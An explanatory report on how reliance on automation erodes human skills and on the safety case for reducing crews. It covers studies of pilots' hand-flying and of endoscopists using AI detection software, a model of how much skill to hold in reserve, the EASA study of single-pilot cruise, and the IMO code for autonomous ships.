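In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) tested how precisely 126 randomly selected airline pilots could fly an approach by hand from raw instrument readings. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience, experience on the aircraft type or the time since flight school. A long-haul captain with 15,000 hours but only a few landings a month may therefore do worse than a junior pilot who makes several short flights a day. In 2010, Matt Ebbatson and colleagues had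 already linked manual handling to recent flying, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026).

These findings are compatible with Casner's more reassuring result about hand-flying, because Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can lose some fine control without making one. Long-haul pilots make few landings partly because their flights are long, so Haslbeck and Hörmann's comparison cannot show how much of the loss comes from automation. Either way, the remedy is more practice, and Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend training aimed at manual skills or moving crews between long-haul and short-haul flying more often.

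Airlines can discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the software that monitors their flight data. At one large airline, this kind of data showed that 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach.

### Doctors who examine with and without AI

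The best-known evidence that people may perform worse without AI after getting used to it comes from a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 doctors at four centres who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the software was on.

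In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the software off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

It is less clear that the doctors had lost skill, because they might have looked less carefully when they were busier. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

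With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also puzzling, because it is lower than their unaided rate before the change, whereas randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection by about 8 points. The drop from the earlier unaided rate could be chance. Something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could also have lowered detection both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors in the trials may already have come to depend on the software, which would have lowered their unaided results and made the software look more useful than it was.

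A change of habit seems a more likely explanation than lack of practice, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations unaided. Someone used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively without the software, and an earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous.

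Later studies did not find a lasting decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not fall, and the doctors who were already good at it kept improving. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden some loss of skill.

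In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform colonoscopies without AI software, then with it, then without it again. Over 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
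|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. This is encouraging for a hospital that plans to remove it, but less so for one that relies on doctors as a backup. If the software fails one morning, the doctors will be in the same position as the Polish ones, who had used it recently and suddenly had to work without it.

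None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who learn the job with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and identifies AI's effect on trainees' later unaided work as the priority for research.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

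An organisation can let a skill decline even if it foresees the loss and pays for every mistake. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a mathematical model to show how. Staff and an automatic checker look for errors together, and the checker sometimes fails. The organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its staff skilled, weighing the cost of practice and training against the harm from errors they miss.

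Evidence from different sources adds up in the model. The total, *E*, is 0.25 for what an untrained person would notice, plus the skill of the staff, plus the checker's contribution, which falls to zero when it fails. If staff wrongly flag 5% of good work, the share of errors they catch is

Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

where Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. Each extra unit of evidence helps less once detection is already high. Suppose the staff have a skill of 0.48. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, one more unit of skill would raise detection from 53% to 64%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it would raise detection from 99.3% to 99.5%. The same unit would be worth about 16 points if the checker failed, but failures are uncommon, so the organisation with the strong checker buys much less skill.

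Gan and Gan calculated the result for three checkers after a long period without failures.

| | Weak checker | Middling checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill of the staff | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

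When the strong checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. The organisation's choice is still reasonable by its own standard, because over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation.

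Gan and Gan chose the model's costs, rate of skill loss and frequency of failures for illustration, so the 99.3% and the 21.5% don't come from any real organisation. The result would also change if a better tool made expert skill more useful, for example by flagging difficult cases that only an expert could resolve. Good intentions may still not be enough, because in the model an organisation that minimises its average losses prepares less for a failure as failures become rarer. Anyone who wants a minimum level of performance during a failure therefore has to require it separately.

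In the model, requiring the organisation with the strong checker to be able to catch half of all errors at any time adds about 15% to its costs, which remain well below those of the organisations with worse checkers. Staff can also catch more errors during a failure, with no extra skill, by accepting more false alarms. If they flag 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, though somebody then has to deal with the good work they flagged.

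### How much skill to hold in reserve

Organisations may plan to retrain people once a machine fails, but existing skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which the work needs a skill level of 1 and staff lose 10% of their skill each period. The checker fails at period 0, and training starts at once but doesn't help until period 4.

The staff must therefore get through periods 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the skill they already have. If they start with *S*, they have 0.9*S* at period 1, 0.81*S* at period 2 and 0.729*S* at period 3. The level at period 3 is the lowest, so 0.729*S* must be at least 1, and

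*S* = 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The power is three, although the delay is four periods, because the staff have lost no skill at period 0 and the new training takes effect in time for period 4. Staff who start with exactly the required level, 1, have enough skill at period 0 but too little from the next period onwards. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the staff need to start with 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the required level.

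The reserve can be smaller if people already in training will finish soon, or if working without the machine is itself good practice. The calculation is most useful for long failures, such as months of false satellite signals in one region. A crew facing a failure in flight has no time to train and must rely on the skill they already have.

### Measuring a skill that nobody is using

The pilots in Gillen's study overestimated their skill, so asking people how skilled they feel is a poor test. Their everyday results are also a poor guide, because these include the machine's help. The organisation has to measure what people can do without the machine, using a simulator or test cases.

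Gan and Gan suggest testing people who do a checking job by planting known errors among verified cases. They would record false alarms as well as catches, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. A standard score called *d′* combines the two figures as *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good work flagged), where *z* is the inverse of Φ. Someone who catches 50% of errors and flags 5% of good work scores 1.645. Squaring this gives 2.71, and subtracting 0.25 for an untrained person leaves a skill of 2.46, the middle figure in the table of checkers.

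The organisation can then test the same person with the machine, and the machine by itself. If the person and machine together do worse than expected from their separate scores, the person may be deferring to the machine, or both may be relying on the same evidence. Repeating the tests over several years shows how fast the skill fades. The tests should include unfamiliar cases that the machine is likely to fail on, because people will face those after a failure.

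A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones is too small to track a decline in skill, because the margin of error on the skill score is several times the loss that Gan and Gan assume for a single period. An organisation would need to pool results from many people or wait longer between tests. To find out whether the machine caused a decline, it could introduce the machine to different teams in random order and compare their unaided scores. This would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study.

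### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. To fly passengers, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning.

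The pilots' rule covers only a small part of what pilots may lose. Three landings give them a few minutes of practice at handling the aircraft near the ground, but none at keeping track of position without a map, which Casner's pilots found harder. Requiring hours on shift has a similar weakness, since a reactor operator can spend a quiet shift mostly watching. But reactor operators must also pass an operating test and practise specified emergencies every year, using a simulator where necessary. This is a better model for other jobs because it checks people's ability to do the work as well as their attendance.

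In 2013 the FAA also urged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training, and the PARC/CAST working group recommended much the same later that year. In January 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

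### When a skill is not worth keeping

Practice costs money and can be dangerous. In March 1967 a Delta Air Lines crew practised landing a DC-8 at New Orleans with two of its four engines throttled back. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Airline pilots now practise such failures in simulators, which removes that risk but adds the cost of the simulator and of their time away from work. Hand-flying on a passenger flight costs less but takes up attention that the pilots might need for traffic or weather, so it is best done in good weather and quiet airspace, which are rather unlike the conditions of the emergency it is meant to prepare them for.

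Practising without the machine may also harm someone other than the person practising. If software helps a doctor find more growths, a patient examined on a day without it is slightly more likely to go home with one the doctor missed. Practising on recorded examinations with known results would be fairer to patients, provided that the skill carries over to live examinations.

People can safely let a skill lapse if something else will protect them in time. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or even zero when a second checking system is good enough or the work can wait. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is working again. An airliner in flight cannot wait, so it needs either capable pilots or an independent second machine.

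The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The stars provide an independent check on a ship's position, but only if the navy still has officers who can navigate by them.

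## Removing a member of the crew

The US Navy could bring back star navigation because its ships still had navigating officers to teach, whereas airlines had removed their navigators. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* lists the five people a long-haul airliner could have in its cockpit in the 1950s: the captain, copilot, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator. Two pilots now do the work of all five, and manufacturers have asked European regulators to let one of them sleep for part of the flight.

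### From five to two

The radio operator was the first crew member to be removed, mostly in the 1940s and 1950s. Long-range radio had relied on Morse code, which got through static that drowned out speech, but sending and reading it quickly took long practice. US rules required a certified operator on any route where the authorities judged Morse necessary. Better voice radios made Morse unnecessary on one route after another, and the pilots took over radio communication. Someone still had to listen for calls through hours of static until the introduction of SELCAL, a device that sounded a chime in the cockpit when a ground station called that aircraft.

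The navigator's work passed to Doppler radar, which measures an aircraft's speed and sideways drift from radio beams reflected off the surface below, and then to inertial navigation. Outside the 48 contiguous states, US rules require an airliner whose position cannot be reliably fixed for more than an hour to carry either a navigator or approved equipment that lets each pilot find the position from their own seat. The pilots' remaining navigation work was to type in the route and check that the aircraft followed it.

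That remaining work could still go badly wrong. On 1 September 1983 a Korean Air Lines 747 with three inertial units and no navigator strayed steadily off its route from Anchorage to Seoul for more than five hours before a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO concluded in 1993 that the autopilot had probably been holding a compass heading instead of following the inertial system, and that the crew had not noticed. A navigator plotting positions independently might well have caught the error. But in 1978 one of the airline's 707s also strayed into Soviet airspace and came under fire, even though it carried a navigator.

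The flight engineer stayed in the crew longest. On large piston-engined airliners, the engineer sat at a side panel and adjusted the fuel mixture and cooling of four engines. From 1948, US rules required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Jet engines needed far less adjustment. Designers also largely automated the fuel, electrical and cabin-pressure systems, and later added computers that monitored the readings and displayed a message when something failed. For designs certified from 1964 onwards, the FAA dropped the weight limit and asked manufacturers to show that the proposed crew could handle the workload.

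The pilots took over the job of handling failures, which are rare but can happen all at once. In November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas A380 shortly after it left Singapore, damaging many other systems. The computers showed the crew dozens of messages, which took about 50 minutes to work through. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because two extra captains were there for a check flight. They landed safely, and two pilots might have done so too, but the flight is weak evidence that two are enough.

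### The task force of 1981

The flight engineer's job ended in a political fight. In 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a stretched version of an existing two-pilot jet, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union, wanted three-person crews on it and on the coming Boeing 757 and 767, and threatened a nationwide stoppage. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, chaired by the former FAA head John McLucas, to determine whether two people could fly the new jets safely.

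The union argued that a third crew member was needed to help watch for other aircraft in crowded skies. A third person could also deal with a failure while the pilots flew, and would leave two people at work if one fell ill. The manufacturers replied that automation had removed most of the engineer's work, and that someone with little to do could distract the pilots. They could also point to the DC-9 and the 737, which airlines had been flying with two pilots since the 1960s. Both sides had money at stake, since the third position provided jobs for the union's members and was a permanent cost to the manufacturers' customers.

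The task force compared the accident records of jets with two and three crew members and found no sign that the third person made flying safer. The comparison is rough, because the aircraft also differed in age, size and routes. But individual accidents also suggest that an extra person is no protection unless somebody has the job of watching the flight path and does it. In 1972 all three members of an Eastern Air Lines crew were so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. In 1978 a Boeing 727 with three crew members and an off-duty captain in the cockpit hit a light aircraft over San Diego in clear weather.

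In July 1981 the task force concluded that two people could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify a third. The union accepted the result. Boeing converted the 767s it had begun building with a flight engineer's station. In 1989 the 747-400 brought the two-pilot cockpit to the largest airliner of the time.

The task force could draw on about fifteen years of airline flying with two-pilot jets, but there is no comparable record for large airliners flown by one pilot. A single pilot is allowed to fly certain small business jets, such as the Pilatus PC-24. However, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) points out that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

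### One pilot flying, one asleep

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet, according to EASA. On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four so that they can take turns to sleep. Under extended minimum-crew operations, a crew of two would take turns flying alone during the cruise, and both would be in their seats for take-off and landing. A more radical idea, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on the aircraft for the whole flight.

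Pilots already fly alone for short periods. In a crew of two, one may nap for up to 45 minutes in the cockpit seat, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new proposal would extend the rest to about two and a half hours and let the resting pilot leave the cockpit. The rest could begin only if the autopilot was on, the aircraft had no serious faults, and no trouble was expected from weather or traffic. The lone pilot would wake the other if the workload grew too high or a difficult decision came up.

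Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault asked EASA between 2019 and 2022 to approve the idea, whereas Forbes BiH dates their first approach to 2017. It adds, citing Reuters, that Airbus worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, a programme that aimed to introduce such flights by 2025.

EASA requires the new way of flying to be at least as safe as the present one. It commissioned a study from a group of research organisations led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which published its conclusions in June 2025.

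### What the researchers did and found

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the results of a review of earlier research, interviews with people in the industry, a survey of 6,300 respondents from the European pilot community and two experiments in realistic simulators. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined sleep, fatigue and boredom. The other, in an A350 simulator, gave lone pilots problems such as a complex system failure and a sick passenger. The researchers then considered how a list of situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, would change with one pilot asleep.

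Some results favoured the proposal. The lone pilots in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, and the experiment detected no effect of grogginess on performance. But so few pilots took part that the experiment could have missed a real difference, and Rutten and colleagues advise caution.

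The engine-fire test was also easier than it sounds, because both pilots were in the cockpit when the fire began. Something else had already ended the rest period, and the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. The test therefore shows how a crew copes with a fire just after coming back together, but not how one pilot copes while the other is still asleep.

Fatigue was the clearest problem. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the period alone, and several believed that they had briefly nodded off. They also said they were bored throughout. Such lapses already happen. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* reports a European Cockpit Association survey in which three in four European pilots described them. Supporters can fairly reply that the change would give pilots more chances to rest, and the study could not determine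 whether they would be better rested overall. But when two pilots are at the controls, one can notice that the other has fallen asleep.

Waking the second pilot takes time too. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. A rule could require the pilot to wait that long before making decisions, but most participants in the A350 experiment found a fixed wait hard to keep to, because they thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit by during an emergency. The captain could instead decide when to start helping, but people judge their own grogginess badly. There may also be very little time. On Air France 447, the captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

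A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In the worst case, a sleeping pilot would have 15 seconds to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues were unsure whether a pilot could do this. They assumed that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, which would protect everyone on board, but the lone pilot could still be without help for some time.

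The lone pilot must stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet. A pilot who cannot wait two and a half hours must leave the controls or wake a colleague who may not be fit to take over.

### If the lone pilot falls ill

Pilots rarely collapse in flight, and when one does, passengers survive in large part because there is a second pilot. US accident records for 1980 to 1989 include 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and in every one the other pilot landed safely. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. This is strong evidence for having a second pilot on those aircraft, though none of them had an emergency landing system like Garmin's.

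Aviation doctors assume there is a second pilot when they calculate how much medical risk is acceptable. Under the 1% rule, a pilot may have up to a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance in any one hour is about one in a million. A sudden collapse is most dangerous during take-off and landing, which take up roughly a tenth of a flight, so the chance of a collapse then is about one in 10 million. Simulator trials suggested that the other pilot would fail to save the aircraft in about one in 100 such cases. The chance of losing the aircraft this way in any one hour is therefore about one in a billion, which is the target for catastrophic failures.

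On an aircraft with only one pilot, a machine would have to supply the last factor of 100. Rutten and colleagues conclude in their single-pilot report that such an aircraft would need to be able to fly and land by itself. The pilot would mainly watch and make decisions when something unforeseen happened, which is close to the job Bainbridge thought people do worst. The cruise-only proposal avoids this problem because both pilots are at the controls when a pilot's collapse is most dangerous.

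During cruise, the difficulty is detecting that the lone pilot is unwell. A 1971 simulator study found that pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, but they may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes. A button that the pilot must press at intervals would reveal a collapse but perhaps not confusion. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights usually have no cabin crew. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

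It is debatable whether a machine needs to match those 90 seconds. An autopilot can hold a steady cruise for much longer without harm if nothing else goes wrong. Subtle incapacitation worries the researchers more, because a confused pilot may do something dangerous before anyone notices. Survey respondents reported seeing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, but this figure is only a rough guide because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness.

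A lone pilot can also crash the plane deliberately. On 24 March 2015 the copilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An eye-tracking camera would not have revealed the danger, because it would have shown him awake and attentive.

### Why cross-checking is hardest to replace

Two pilots share the work and can cover for each other in case of illness, but they also check each other's actions, from the height set in the autopilot to the decision to divert. In the A350 experiment, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake came to light only after the other pilot returned and the two went through the facts, options and risks together. One mistake in a small experiment is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, and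 pairs of pilots choose wrong airports too. But it does show how a second pilot can help catch an error, and almost all the participants were concerned about losing that check.

A machine can do some of this checking. If a controller sends a new height by text message, software can compare it with the height the pilot enters, because the right answer is already in digital form. To check a choice of airport, the software would have to weigh the passenger's condition, the weather, the runway and the medical care nearby, and then decide whether the pilot's answer was a mistake or a reasonable preference. The assistants CASSY and Pilot's Associate had trouble with this in the 1990s.

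Pilots could check their own work, but a pilot who has misread a weather report will probably rely on the same misreading during the check. Waking a sleeping colleague works only if the pilot realises that help is needed, and a pilot who is confidently wrong will not.

Engineers can describe incapacitation in advance, so they can design sensors to detect it and measure how often those sensors fail. But nobody can write a complete list of the mistakes a colleague might catch, and airlines have no good count of those caught in the past. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that made up for losing that colleague.

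A second pilot does not catch every error. In Skitka's experiments with students, pairs made as many automation errors as individuals, and neither pilot of the Korean 747 noticed that the autopilot was set wrongly. A fair test would compare a lone pilot using the new equipment with real two-pilot crews, and would include the errors that those crews fail to catch.

### What the study could not judge

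The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding the proposal unsafe. The manufacturers had told them that future aircraft would monitor the pilot, support briefings and help with failures, but gave no details of how these systems would work, so the team could not estimate how effective they would be. The simulators represented today's aircraft. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) also quotes the qualification that the conclusion takes "the current cockpit design" as its reference.

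Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep unfinished designs secret, but they cannot expect others to trust equipment that nobody outside the company has examined. They bear the burden of proof, as they do for any new aircraft. The study therefore justifies keeping two pilots at the controls for now, but it cannot show that a better cockpit would fail.

Another disagreement is about how to add up the risks. The researchers mostly considered each situation separately and asked for a replacement at least as good as the second pilot in each, whereas EASA aims for an equivalent level of safety overall. A manufacturer could argue that automatic emergency descents and automatic responses to collision warnings would save more lives than would be lost by removing the cross-check. This argument is legitimate in principle, but airlines could install the same equipment and keep both pilots awake,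 so the fair comparison is with a well-equipped crew of two.

### Airbus, the unions and EASA

Airbus presents the change as a better way to organise long flights. According to Travel Tomorrow, the company says new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". Rutten and colleagues list the aims Airbus set out in 2022, including detecting drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, reducing errors and allowing a safe toilet break.

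Airlines would save money if two pilots could fly routes that now need three or four, but this depends on longer permitted duty periods. Under the present limits on pilots' working hours, Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment and training. They found no sign that regulators planned to allow longer duty periods.

The pilots' unions oppose the idea in any phase of flight. Vereinigung Cockpit, the German union, argues in FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab* that a lone pilot's workload in a critical situation would be much higher, and that no system will be able to replace a pilot in the foreseeable future. It also rejects moving the second pilot to a ground station, because the radio link could be slow or open to attack. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international federation of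 pilots' associations, IFALPA, said the study validated its concerns but was "not a final verdict". The unions' members have jobs to lose, but they also know first-hand what a second pilot does on an ordinary night flight.

According to Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, the researchers consulted manufacturers, including Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, and pilots' associations, including IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association. The subject was so sensitive that EASA kept the researchers away from public conferences and asked them to stop updating their website.

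EASA has meanwhile moved further from a decision on reduced-crew flights. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency postponed its target from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025. According to AIN, EASA's safety plan of the same month already put the development of new cockpit technology ahead of any proposal for such flights. EASA's goal is a "smart cockpit", with equipment that reduces workload and supports the crew. The rulemaking task was originally titled *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. In EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the same task covers "advanced flight deck technologies (smart cockpits)" and is on hold with no dates, so the 2030 target is no longer a reliable guide. If manufacturers develop the equipment for two-pilot crews first, airlines will gain evidence about it without giving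 up the second pilot.

### How to judge a crew cut

A fair judgement starts with a list of everything the person does. European certification rules for large aircraft provide a first draft: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. The list also needs the work that appears only when something goes wrong, such as catching a colleague's mistake, noticing that the colleague is ill, or helping when three things fail together. Manuals are a poor source for this work, but observers can find it by sitting in on ordinary flights, and interviewers can find it by asking crews about particular incidents, as Klein did with fire commanders.

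Next, the assessor should name the particular device or person that will take over each item. "Automation" is too vague, and a device that exists only as a design aim does not count. If a colleague takes on the work, the assessor should add it to everything else that colleague must do at the worst moment, because several small additions can need doing in the same minute. If a device takes over a check, it should not depend on the information it checks.

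The next step is a test in abnormal conditions. The table applies these steps to the second pilot during cruise, with a suggested test for each item.

| What the second pilot does | Proposed replacement | A test that would be hard enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the flying and the radio | Autopilot, text messages, on-screen procedures | A complex failure that also disconnects the autopilot |
| Notices that the other pilot is ill | Cameras, response button, visits by cabin crew | A pilot in sunglasses who acts slightly confused |
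| Takes over at once | Autopilot, until the sleeping pilot is ready | Loss of cabin pressure while the colleague is in deep sleep |
| Catches wrong decisions | Software for predictable tasks, nothing yet for most others | A diversion in which the obvious airport is unsuitable |
| Covers a toilet break | A design aim, with no details published | An urgent need soon after the colleague falls asleep |

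The crews in such tests should not know what is coming, and full crews should face the same problems for comparison. The tests also need enough crews, because even if 20 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven. If a cell in the middle column is empty, there is nothing to test, and the question can be decided without one.

Even a cut in crew that passes should be reversible for some years. On 29 September 2026 the FAA withdrew permission for one pilot to fly several older Cessna Citation models, business jets certified for two (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The permission had lasted 40 years, and its withdrawal affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The owners now have to find a second pilot, but the aircraft still have a second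 seat and set of controls.

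## Operating with nobody on board

The Citation owners can put a second pilot back more easily than a shipowner can put a crew back on a ship built without a bridge or cabins. When nobody is on board, supervisors depend on a radio or satellite link for everything they see and every command they send. Because supervisors no longer have to be on board, owners have a financial reason to have each supervisor watch several vehicles.

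A short delay on the link to a remote operator matters less for a ship than for a car. In two seconds, a ship at 12 knots moves about 12 metres, a fraction of its own length, while a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 metres, which is enough to hit somebody. But the link can also fail completely, so a crewless vehicle needs a safe state it can reach without help. A car can usually pull over, while an aircraft has to land. A ship can stop or anchor in some places, but a stopped ship drifts, and in a narrow channel it obstructs other vessels.

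### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the first worldwide rules for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July but is not binding. It aims for the safety expected of a conventional ship, and mostly sets goals instead of prescribing equipment.

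The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. In practice this means ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The Code excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft. It applies to individual functions, so it can cover a crewed ship if software or someone ashore does part of the crew's work. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, approves the ship and decides whether the existing rules are enough.

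Each ship needs an operating domain, which the Code calls its Operational Envelope. This defines where the ship may go and in what weather, traffic and radio coverage. It also defines which tasks people and machines do on each part of the voyage. A traffic limit might be a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Each automated system also has its own, narrower domain and should be able to detect when it has left that domain.

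If fog blinds a ship's cameras but its radar still works, the camera system is outside its domain. The ship as a whole may still be inside its own domain, perhaps at a lower speed. Under the Code, this is a degraded state. If the radar then fails, the ship has probably left its Operational Envelope and must enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined and tested beforehand. If it cannot stay in that state, the operators turn to a contingency plan.

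The Code leaves the choice of fallback state to the designers. A ship might hold its position with thrusters, slow down on a steady heading, or drop an anchor, which must work by remote or automatic command. The state they choose must not create an intolerable risk. Stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a strait, so a ship may need several fallback states. Under the Code, more than one should be available at any time if the risk assessment calls for it.

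According to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by the ship-certification company DNV, a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag state. The data link must keep its full capacity after any single failure, and if capacity falls for another reason, urgent data go first. Only one place may have control at a time, and displays ashore and on the ship must show which place has it. A similar display would have helped the crew of the Manawanui, who did not realise that the autopilot was steering.

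The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Instead, each ship has its own document stating how many qualified people it needs, and a centre with several ships needs a plan for covering all of them. A flag state that approved a centre for one ship may have to review its assumptions when the centre adds a second.

### A master ashore

Every ship under the Code must have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore if nobody is on board, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. A new master must have time to understand the situation before taking over.

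The master must also approve the voyage plan and any change to it, and still has a duty to help people in distress. A crewless ship therefore needs rescue equipment that people in the water can use on their own, a safe place for them on board, and a way for them to talk to the centre.

Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on a late draft of the code, that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The adopted text largely avoids the contradiction because it defines an autonomous process as one that can choose its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A system can meet that definition while someone watches it and is able to stop it.

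The harder problem is practical. Under the Code, remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over from the automation "without risk to the outcome of the task". Few of the people monitoring the automation in experiments could have met that standard, even though they were sitting in front of the system. An officer on a bridge can feel the ship roll, hear another ship's horn and look out of the window, whereas an operator ashore has only the sensor data sent over the link.

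The Code also requires operators to have ample time and enough information to take over, which is sensible, but it does not say how much of either is enough. IMO plans to learn from experience before making the rules binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives this timetable:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Start on a framework for collecting experience with the voluntary Code |
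| 2028 | Develop the binding version |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt it |
| 1 January 2032 | Binding version takes effect |

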